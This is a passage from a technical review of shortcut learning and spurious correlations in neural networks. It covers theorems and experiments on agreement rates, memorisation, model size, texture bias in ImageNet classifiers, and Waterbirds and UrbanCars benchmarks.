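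"Rare enough" means that the minority share must become much smaller than 1/log d as d increases. For an input of a thousand bits, 1/log d is 0.14, and for a million bits it is 0.07. The theorem describes what happens as the input becomes very large, so it does not give an agreement rate at which a network of a particular size would fail. It also covers only a training run of limited length, so it does not establish whether the network would learn XOR with more training.

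LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence for a minority share that stays constant, such as 5 percent, at every input size. In simulations with 100 bits and ten neurons, the spurious feature still dominated at p = 90 percent. With larger minority shares, the spurious weights rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The neurons again divided into separate groups, and the spurious feature did not disappear.

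They also analysed a single idealised neuron that has already learned the spurious bit as well as the data justify. The weight on XOR then grows exponentially at a rate of

2p(1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p)).

The first part of the formula is half the factor found by Qiu and colleagues. The logarithm appears because the neuron's output weight is as large as its spurious weight, and a larger output weight speeds up learning of both features. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, it takes 1.2 times as long to overtake the spurious weight at p = 90 percent as at 80 percent, 1.7 times as long at 95 percent, and 5.3 times as long at 99 percent. As with 4p(1 − p), the time increases smoothly with no threshold, but more gently.

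The theorem and the experiments by Qiu and colleagues agree more than they seem to. The network that learned the core feature at p = 90 percent had as much time and data as it needed, while the theorem covers training only up to the point where the network would have learned XOR alone. The mathematical results also cover only two-layer networks with binary inputs, one core feature and one spurious feature.

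### How training time and data move the threshold

If a high agreement rate mainly delays the core feature, the rate at which a network appears to fail depends on when training stops. The factor 4p(1 − p) gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that training lasts B times as long as the network would need at p = 50 percent, and that the slowdown applies throughout. The network then has enough time to learn the core feature only if p is below

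½ · (1 + √(1 − 1/B)).

| Training time relative to what the core feature needs at p = 50% | Highest agreement rate at which the network learns the core feature |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 79% |
| 2 times | 85% |
| 5 times | 95% |
| 10 times | 97% |
| 25 times | 99% |

The same network on the same task could therefore seem to have a threshold at 79 percent or at 99 percent. These values are uncertain, because the slowdown weakens later in training and the formula ignores the other causes of delay that Qiu and colleagues propose. The values also apply only when new examples keep arriving. With a fixed dataset, extra epochs repeat the same minority examples, and the network may memorise them instead of learning the core feature. A dataset of 40,000 examples contains 8,000 minority examples at p = 80 percent but 400 at 99 percent.

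How much a spurious feature slows learning also depends on whether the network is pretrained. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on pictures that joined a photograph of a car or truck, the core feature, to a simpler image. At p = 95 percent, networks trained from scratch did worst when the simpler image was a handwritten 0 or 1. They did better when it was a 7 or 9, or a dress or coat, pairs that are harder to tell apart. Pretrained networks were much less sensitive to the choice of spurious image and were also less harmed by higher agreement rates. They could already extract most of what they needed to recognise the vehicle, so the spurious feature had less learning to delay. On Waterbirds, a network trained from scratch failed to learn the birds.

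The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also affect how much a network relies on a spurious feature. Barsbey (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on images that contained a bright digit and a dim one, one of which was the spurious feature. Networks trained with higher learning rates tended to use the core feature more and were more accurate on the test images. Two laboratories could therefore measure different thresholds on identical images because they used different learning rates.

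## Model size and the memorising of exceptions

A network can reach zero training error on Waterbirds without learning to recognise the birds. It can use the background to classify the majority images and memorise the 240 exceptions by details specific to each one. Memorising takes spare capacity, so larger networks might memorise more.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size to test its effect on reliance on spurious features. An overparameterised model is larger than necessary to reach zero training error.

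### Larger models with upweighted exceptions

In their main experiments, they divided the loss on each image by its group's share of the training set, so that all four groups counted equally. Each image of a waterbird on land therefore counted about 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land. For CelebA, they trained a ten-layer ResNet and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed the outputs of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 through 1 to 10,000 random units and fitted a logistic regression to the result. They reported error, which is 100 percent minus accuracy.

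| Worst-group test error | Best small model, upweighted | Models with zero training error, upweighted | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% | Over 50% at every size |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | About 44% |

Average test error moved the other way and fell as the models grew.

The best small models did not fit their training data. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4 percent of its worst training group. A model this small cannot memorise the upweighted exceptions, so it can reduce their loss only by using the core feature. A large model can fit every image however the images are weighted, so upweighting has little influence on which features it uses. A strong penalty on large network parameters, which stops a large model from fitting every image, lowered its worst-group error again.

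Small models also do badly with standard training, but for a different reason. The exceptions contribute so little to the average loss that a small model can keep that loss low without fitting them.

### When size hurts

Sagawa and colleagues then simulated 3,000 data points with an agreement rate of 90 percent. Each point had 100 core numbers, centred on the label (+1 or −1) with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious numbers, centred on the spurious feature's value with a variance of 1. With upweighting, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55 percent. When they replaced the spurious numbers with uninformative noise, a large model did best.

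They proposed that large models favour whichever solution requires memorising fewer points. The average of the 100 core numbers has a variance of 1, so its sign gives the correct label about 84 percent of the time. A model using only the core numbers would have to memorise the other 16 percent, or about 480 points. A model can identify the spurious feature almost perfectly from the spurious numbers, so if it used them it would have to memorise only the 300 minority points.

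The researchers varied two quantities:

- **The majority share, p.** Raising it made size more harmful. At p = 50 percent, large models did better than all the small ones.
- **How informative the spurious numbers are compared with the core ones.** They measured this as the core variance divided by the spurious variance, which was 100 in the main simulation. Small models did better than large ones only when the ratio was at least 1.

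Size hurt only when both quantities were high enough.

### The theorem

To prove that this can happen, Sagawa and colleagues used a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, the noise patterns of any two images are almost at right angles. The classifier can then change its score for one image, without affecting the others, by putting weight on that image's noise pattern. This is what memorising means in the proof.

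Without a penalty, logistic regression on data it can fit perfectly approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training image a margin of at least 1. An image's margin is the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label. Upweighting does not change the max-margin classifier, so the result also covers standard training.

The proof compares the squared size of the weights, ‖w‖², for two ways of fitting the data:

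- with the shortcut and no core feature, ‖w‖² can be as small as a + b · n_min / v;
- with the core feature and no shortcut, ‖w‖² is at least c · n / v.

Here n is the number of images, n_min is the number of minority images, v is the total variance of the noise, and a, b and c are constants. If minority images are rare enough, using the shortcut requires smaller weights. The full proof extends the argument to classifiers that use both features.

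The theorem applies only when the agreement rate is at least 99.95 percent and there are at least 100 minority images, so the dataset must have at least 200,100 images. The core feature must also be noisy enough that its sign is right at most 84 percent of the time, the shortcut must be almost free of noise, and v must not exceed the number of majority images divided by 360,000. Under these conditions, the worst-group error with enough noise numbers is at least two thirds, which is worse than guessing, while an upweighted classifier without noise numbers can keep the error below a quarter. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but the evidence for it at agreement rates of 90 or 95 percent comes from the experiments.

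### Why a perfect core feature does not protect a network

In Waterbirds, the bird always defines the label, so the theorem's assumption of a noisy core feature does not fit the task well. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why networks still fail when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

They began with a case where the classifier does not rely on the shortcut, using two features of +1 or −1 as in Li's model. The margins are again k + s for majority images and k − s for minority images, where k is the weight on the core feature and s the weight on the shortcut, and both margins must be at least 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are k = 1 and s = 0. The max-margin classifier therefore ignores the shortcut at every agreement rate below 100 percent, because k − s must be at least 1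 whether there is one exception or a thousand.

Real images differ from this case because some birds or digits are harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier using only digit shape needed larger weights as the number of training images grew, possibly because larger samples contain more hard cases. Fitting only the minority images therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole training set, a difference they call a geometric skew. A classifier can then use the shortcut for the majority images and small weights on the core feature for the minority.

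Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority from the core feature, divided by the size needed to fit every image. For a shortcut with values of +1 and −1, they proved that its weight s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an image's margin by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify an image whose margin was 1. When r is close to 1, the upper limit keeps the weight close to zero. When r is above 0.25, the lower limit is negative and gives no information. Because the formula uses r instead of p, finding a threshold requires measuring how r depends on p in a particular dataset.

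Even without a geometric skew, training may stop before the network has discarded the shortcut. At the start, every image has about the same influence, so gradient descent gives the shortcut a weight proportional to 2p − 1. The updates that would remove this weight shrink as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They proved that the shortcut's contribution, relative to the core feature's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is training time. Halving it therefore means squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 units to a million. It shrinks more slowly when p is higher, which resembles the delays found with Boolean features.

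### The margin argument

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a linear classifier can rely more on a shortcut than on a perfectly predictive core feature, even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples. Each example had 300 numbers: a core feature of +1 or −1, a shortcut of +10 or −10, and 298 noise values. With 1,000 training examples and p = 90 percent, the classifier reached 100 percent training accuracy but scored below 40 percent on an inverted test set, even after 50,000 epochs.

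The max-margin classifier's preference for small weights explains why this can happen. Using only the core feature requires a weight of 1, so the squared size is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives every majority example the same margin of 1, with a squared size of only 0.01. Each minority example then has a margin of −1 and needs another 2 from its noise. If the noise consists of d independent numbers with a variance of 1, and the patterns do not overlap, this adds about 4/d per exception. For k exceptions, the total is

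0.01 + 4k/d.

With 10 exceptions and 10,000 noise numbers, the total is 0.014, far less than the 1 needed for the core feature. With 1,000 exceptions, the total would be 0.41.

Real noise patterns overlap slightly, so the theorem by Puli and colleagues has stricter conditions. The minority must be less than a tenth of the data, d must be large compared with the number of exceptions, and the shortcut must be scaled up enough. Under these conditions, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. The first condition means that the shortcut agrees with the label in more than 90 percent of the data. The theorem does not cover lower rates, so it does not establish 90 percent as a threshold.

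They also proved that a classifier with the same margin on every training example must ignore the shortcut if the examples outnumber the weights. In the two-feature case, this is because k + s can equal k − s only if s is zero. In their experiments on images and text, shortcut learning decreased when the loss function discouraged margins above a target.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the effect of noise by training on similar data with and without it. The core feature always predicted the label, while the shortcut was five times as large as the core feature and matched the label in 90 percent of examples. The model trained without noise learned the shortcut first, then switched to the core feature to fit the exceptions. With noise in the data, the model memorised the exceptions instead and kept using the shortcut.

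These results agree once their assumptions are set side by side:

| Setting | Core feature | Noise or detail for memorising | What decides conflicts on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's two-feature model | Always right | None | Core feature |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, features of ±1 | Always right | None | Core feature |
| Bayat and colleagues, without noise | Always right, but smaller than the shortcut | None | Core feature |
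| Bayat and colleagues, with noise | Always right, but smaller than the shortcut | Yes | Shortcut |
| Puli and colleagues | Always right, but smaller than the shortcut | Yes | Shortcut, if exceptions are few enough |
| Sagawa and colleagues, theorem | Right at most 84% of the time | Yes | Shortcut, if exceptions are rare enough |

Photographs contain plenty of detail that is specific to one image, so they resemble the settings with noise more closely.

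### Signs of memorising inside networks

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for memorised exceptions in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For each group, they switched off up to three channels (the network's feature detectors), choosing those with the largest gradients for that group. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority groups but by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. Test accuracy on the minority groups stayed relatively stable, as expected if the channels had stored individual training images.

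However, this network had not memorised most of its exceptions. It correctly classified only 48 percent of the landbirds on water in the training set and 36 percent of those in the test set. The largest change, 12 points, is about 22 of the 184 landbirds on water.

*FairDropout* (2025) reports that fewer neurons need to be switched off to change a network's prediction for a minority image than for a majority one. Memorising would explain this, but so would nearly balanced evidence from the bird and the background, since a small change could then alter the prediction. The difference between training and test accuracy is therefore more direct evidence of memorising than the number of neurons.

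### The share of exceptions and their number

At p = 95 percent, a network that relies on the spurious feature would have to memorise 250 exceptions in a dataset of 5,000 images, but 50,000 in a dataset of a million. The theories differ on whether the share or the number of exceptions matters. In the theorem by Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature is noisy, so a network that relies on it must also memorise a fixed fraction of all images. Both options therefore become harder as the dataset grows, and the share of exceptions determines which one the network favours. In the example by Puli and colleagues, the core feature is equally hard to use at any dataset size, while memorising becomes harder as the number of exceptions rises. Collecting more images at the same agreement rate should then eventually favour the core feature, unless the amount of noise the network can use for memorising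 grows too.

Two experiments changed the share while keeping the exceptions largely the same. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one whose spurious feature agreed with the label and one whose spurious feature conflicted with it. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the conflicting copies 10 to 1 (p = 91 percent). Duplicates add no new images to fit, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The share therefore matters even when the number of different exceptions is fixed.

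Sagawa and colleagues changed the share in the other direction by randomly discarding images until every group was the same size as the smallest. On CelebA, this kept all 1,387 blond men but only 3.4 percent of the training set. A large network trained on the reduced set had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with over 60 percent when trained on all the images with upweighting. Larger models also did better than smaller ones on the reduced set. Discarding images made the two hair-colour classes equal in size as well, which may account for some of the improvement.

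The number of exceptions matters too. In the parity experiments by Qiu and colleagues, networks learned the core feature less reliably from 20,000 examples than from 40,000 at the same agreement rates. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the dataset.

### Larger pretrained networks

Later studies mostly found that larger pretrained networks do no worse on the rarest groups, and often do better. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, used standard training without upweighting. The worst-group error of pretrained ResNets fell on Waterbirds as they grew from 18 to 152 layers, but size made little difference on CelebA. Networks trained from scratch did not get better or worse with size.

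In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all the layers of pretrained networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters. Larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, but only when the classes were balanced in a way that suited the dataset. Otherwise, greater size had no effect or lowered accuracy. With suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising well beyond the size at which networks fitted every training image, so enlarging a network past that point does not always make it worse on exceptions.

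The pretrained features may explain the difference from the 2020 results. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues enlarged the model by adding random combinations of the same ResNet-18 features. The larger model could memorise more images, but its features described the birds no better. A larger pretrained network usually has better features as well, so it needs to memorise fewer images to fit the training set.

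Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) provide more recent evidence for this in *A^2*. They fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features of DINOv2, a family of image networks pretrained without labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.7 percent with 21 million parameters and 92.8 percent with 1.1 billion. On the version of Spawrious that pairs groups of dog breeds with groups of backgrounds, it rose from 25.0 to 52.4 percent. The larger networks did better even though their last-layer attention, which weights different parts of the image, was less concentrated on the bird.

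Results are less favourable for models that match images to written descriptions. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 such models without training them on the benchmarks. The rank correlation between parameter count and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons where only model size differed, the larger model's worst-group accuracy averaged 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, although the UrbanCars results were split almost evenly between gains and losses.

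The amount of pretraining data was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41. Data selection also seemed to matter. Models trained on a filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. These models never saw the benchmarks' training images, so they could not have memorised the exceptions in them. Any shortcuts they used came from associations in their pretraining data, and Sarridis and colleagues did not measure the agreement rates of those associations.

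## Texture, watermarks and backgrounds in ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Nobody controlled how often each class appears with a particular texture, background or watermark, and few researchers have measured it. Most studies therefore take a trained network, change a feature in the test images and measure how its predictions change. This shows how much the network relies on the feature, but not how strong a correlation between the feature and the label in the training data led to that reliance.

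### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made pictures in which the two cues point to different categories:

1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, from 16 categories such as cats, cars and clocks, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.
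2. They combined the two with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 pictures, including a cat with an elephant's skin.
3. They asked people and networks to assign each picture to one of the 16 categories.

A ResNet-50 classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant. The test measures shape bias, which is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

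| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Texture is less obviously spurious than a grass background, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. But when an image of a cat is given the texture of elephant skin, people still call it a cat, so by their judgement texture does not define the label.

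The same paper gives some idea of how well texture predicts the label in ImageNet. A BagNet classifies an image from small patches, without combining them into a larger shape. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, the correct class was among its five best guesses for 70.0 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small local patterns therefore carry a lot of information about the class, but the 70.0 percent does not measure how often texture alone agrees with the label, because a patch can also contain colour or a bit of outline.

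Geirhos and colleagues removed most of the label information in texture by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The BagNet's score fell to 10.0 percent when they trained and tested it on these pictures, while the ResNet-50 still reached 79.0 percent. Training on them also raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 percent, so the same architecture can favour either shape or texture, depending on whether texture predicts the label in training. The experiment tests only two strengths of correlation between texture and label, ImageNet's natural one and roughly zero, so it cannot show where between them the preference changes.

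### How training images affect texture bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether the preference for texture comes from the networks or from their data. They first trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One dataset showed large letters made of small copies of a different letter, so both cues were equally recoverable. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so their design does not prevent them from learning shape.

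A larger influence was data augmentation, the random changes that developers make to training images. A standard one cuts out a random part of the picture, sometimes as little as 8 percent of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop can lose most of an object's outline but keep its texture, which makes shape less reliable in training. When the researchers cropped only from the centre, the ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 percent. Other changes make texture or colour less reliable, and their effects added up:

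| Training of a ResNet-50, each row adding to the one above | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied to more of the images | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 5.5 points over the series but hardly changed in the first three steps. Replacing convolution with attention made little difference to shape bias, which was 20.2 percent with attention and 23.2 percent without it.

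Even a network that usually classifies images by texture also encodes shape. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained a new linear classifier on the late features of a ResNet-50, it identified the shape in 66.2 percent of pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, and the texture in 80.9 percent. Chance was about 6 percent. As on Waterbirds, the network had learned more about one feature than its predictions showed.

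The shape-bias figure counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture in a picture. The first network in the table matched the shape in 11.7 percent of the pictures and the texture in 48.4 percent, so the figure leaves out its answers for the remaining 40 percent.

### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test itself. They point out that the texture images also contain colours and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. Human participants also chose their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

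*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the objection about backgrounds. Removing background texture from the test images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images had raised it on the original test. Changing the test images alone can therefore raise a network's score.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time, leaving the others as intact as possible, instead of putting cues in conflict. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape too. A smoothing filter reduced texture while preserving edges, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of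 accuracy on the unaltered ones.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

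Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and that modern training reduces this reliance.

The alterations differ in strength, which makes the comparison between columns less reliable. By the paper's own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the texture in a sample of ImageNet pictures, and the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18 percent of the shape. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have lowered the network's accuracy more. Comparing people with networks within one column avoids this problem. Reducing texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about 20 percent and people's by only 2 percent, so that network depended on texture more than people do.

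*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the original conflict pictures are hard to recognise by either shape or texture. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from all 1,000 classes, they named the shape in 4 percent of the pictures and the texture in 21 percent. People also often disagreed about the textures. Kim and colleagues made new pictures that each show only a clear shape or only a clear texture, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct class. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, a ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on the new pictures, compared with 0.77 on the old ones.

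The new result does not show that shape would win half of all conflicts. It comes from pictures without a competing cue, and from different classes for shape and texture, which the researchers chose because the cue was distinctive. A network could recognise both cues equally well alone and still follow texture when they disagree. The methods answer different questions:

| Method | What the network receives | What it measures |
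|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | The shape of one class with the texture of another | Which cue decides a conflict |
| Suppression | A normal picture with one cue weakened | How much accuracy depends on that cue |
| Isolated cues | A shape or a texture alone | Whether the network can use the cue without the other |
| A new linear classifier | The network's internal features for a picture | Whether the network encodes the cue |

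Only the cue-conflict test measures reliance in the same sense as the coloured-digit and Waterbirds experiments, but texture covers more of its images than shape does. There is therefore good evidence that older ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape, although the 78 percent figure probably overstates how much.

### Colour, shape and texture at equal strength

ImageNet classifiers may rely on texture because it predicts the label better than other features do or because networks learn it more easily. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, distinguished between these explanations using artificial pictures of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which two of the features always agreed with the label, then tested how well a linear classifier could recover each one from the network.

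Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks, so training favoured the features that were easiest to extract at the start. Shape's advantage over texture reverses the usual result on ImageNet, which suggests that a CNN's preference between them depends on how the images present each cue and how well the cue predicts the label.

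They then made one feature define the label and varied how often a second feature agreed with it, from 10 percent (chance, with ten values) to 90 percent. Over most of this range, the trained AlexNet encoded the second feature less well than an untrained network, by a roughly constant amount. At 90 percent, it encoded the feature slightly better. This looks like a threshold for what the network encodes, but the experiment did not test whether the second feature determined the network's classification when the two features disagreed.

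A third experiment used rows of bits instead of pictures. The harder feature required an XOR computation and matched the label 90 percent of the time. The easier one, which a single layer could extract, matched it between 50 and 100 percent of the time. A small network already relied more on the easier feature when that feature matched the label only 80 percent of the time. The network had only 256 training examples, which may have made the harder feature especially difficult to learn.

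*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which cues networks follow when several predict the label equally well. The training images showed simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation all agreed with the label in every image. In the test images, the cues disagreed with one another. A fully connected network and a vision transformer followed colour almost every time, and their accuracy for the other three cues was at chance. A small ResNet also followed colour, but picked up some information about size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was removed as a cue, size became the dominant cue.

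To explain the order, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue's labels with less than 1 percent training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while orientation needed more than the 273,000 parameters of the largest network they tried. More of a network's possible weight settings produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. They also took networks that already used shape, size or orientation, randomly changed their weights and trained them again. With larger changes, training increasingly led the networks to use colour.

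When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well in photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This preference was weaker than the one for colour, and none of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used unlabelled features.

These rankings depend on the images used. In the experiments on object size described earlier, Wolff and Wolff found no consistent preference for colour, shape or texture once each feature covered the same area. Scimeca and colleagues also tested only p = 100 percent, so their ranking shows which cue networks prefer when every cue predicts the label perfectly, but not how many exceptions would change that preference.

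### Watermarks, bird feeders and backgrounds

Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, found a watermark shortcut in ImageNet's carton class. Many of the class's training images have a Chinese watermark across the centre, often the name of a carton factory, but none of its validation images do. A ResNet-50 classified 48 percent of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76 percent of all validation images.

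They then added a similar watermark to every validation picture. The ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. The rise is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the fall, even though it comes from only 50 carton pictures, because a mark across an object should otherwise make it harder to recognise. Much of the 26.7-point fall probably came from the mark obscuring the objects, since the average probability that the network assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points.

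The researchers did not count the watermarked cartons, so the agreement rate is unknown. The overall rate would not be very informative anyway, because cartons make up only about one in 1,000 training images. The share of cartons with a watermark and the share of watermarked images that show cartons matter more.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features, which they define as features that can trigger a class when its object is absent. They split a network's evidence for each class into separate components, and a person checked which of the strongest ones showed something other than the object. After a second person reviewed the results, the list contained 322 features in 233 classes.

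One spurious feature is the bird feeder in the hummingbird class. A feeder is visible in 15 percent of the training pictures of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15 percent. Hummingbird feeders appear in no other class. Four networks, including three with ordinary training, classified pictures of feeders without any birds as hummingbirds. They did so even when bees were on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

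This association is far weaker than the one in Waterbirds by the usual measure. If hummingbirds make up one in 1,000 images, the correlation coefficient between "feeder" and "hummingbird" is about 0.39 if only fully visible feeders count, and 0.55 if partly visible ones count too. With two balanced classes, a feature would have those correlations if it agreed with the label in about 69 and 77 percent of images.

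Such a modest correlation can do harm because it is one-sided. At least 70 percent of the hummingbird pictures have no feeder, so the network must also learn to recognise the bird. But no training picture shows a feeder with a different label, so training does not penalise the network for treating a feeder as strong evidence of a hummingbird. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the test pictures have the same pattern.

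In other cases, two classes share the feature. Water jets appear in images of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats. Networks misclassify many fountains with water jets as fireboats. Neuhaus and colleagues give no counts for this pair.

Backgrounds are harder to count because every picture has one. *Noise or Signal* (2020) tested them with ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet, and found that networks could classify pictures fairly accurately from the background alone. To measure how much networks use the background when the object is present, the researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds from pictures of the same class, then onto backgrounds from random classes. The difference in accuracy is called the background gap. Both sets contain pasted objects, so traces of the editing cannot explain the gap.

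Li and colleagues measured a gap of 5.2 points for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. That is small compared with the losses on Waterbirds, which has only two classes. The gap is an average over all objects and backgrounds, so the losses for particular combinations could be much larger.

### Two shortcuts at once

An ImageNet picture can contain a texture, a background and a watermark that all point to the same class. UrbanCars makes it possible to study such combinations at known strengths. Its two classes are urban cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks. The scene behind each car is urban or rural, and the object beside it is, for example, a fire hydrant or a cow. Each of these features matches the car at the usual rate of 95 percent, independently of the other:

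| Background | Object beside the car | Share of training images | Approximate number out of 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Misleads | Matches | 4.75% | 380 |
| Matches | Misleads | 4.75% | 380 |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.25% | 20 |

When the background and object indicate the same type of car, that type is correct 99.7 percent of the time. Two features that each match the label 95 percent of the time can therefore act together like one much stronger feature.

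With standard training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.6 percent on the training mix. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points when only the object was, and 69.2 points when both were. In a rerun with three random seeds, Alavi measured losses of 8.3, 10.1 and 61.4 points, respectively. In both experiments, the loss with both features misleading was more than twice the sum of the separate losses. This is consistent with the network adding up its evidence, with the car usually outweighing one misleading feature but not two. Alavi also found that swapping only the background changed the network's prediction for 22.9 percent of the images, and swapping only the object changed it for 18.0 percent.

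Li and colleagues then tried to correct the networks, either with labels for both spurious features or with labels for only one. They used group DRO, the reweighting method described earlier, and subsampling, which discards images until the labelled groups are the same size.

| Training | Spurious features with labels | Change when the background misleads | Change when the object misleads | Change when both mislead |
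|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

Correcting for one shortcut made the network rely more on the other, which the paper compares to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole.

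The factor 4p(1 − p) from the work on Boolean features suggests a reason. Once a network has learned to use the background at p = 95 percent, the gradient for every other independent feature falls to 19 percent of its original size. Making the background uninformative restores the gradient for both the car and the object beside it, so the network learns the object first if it is easier to learn.

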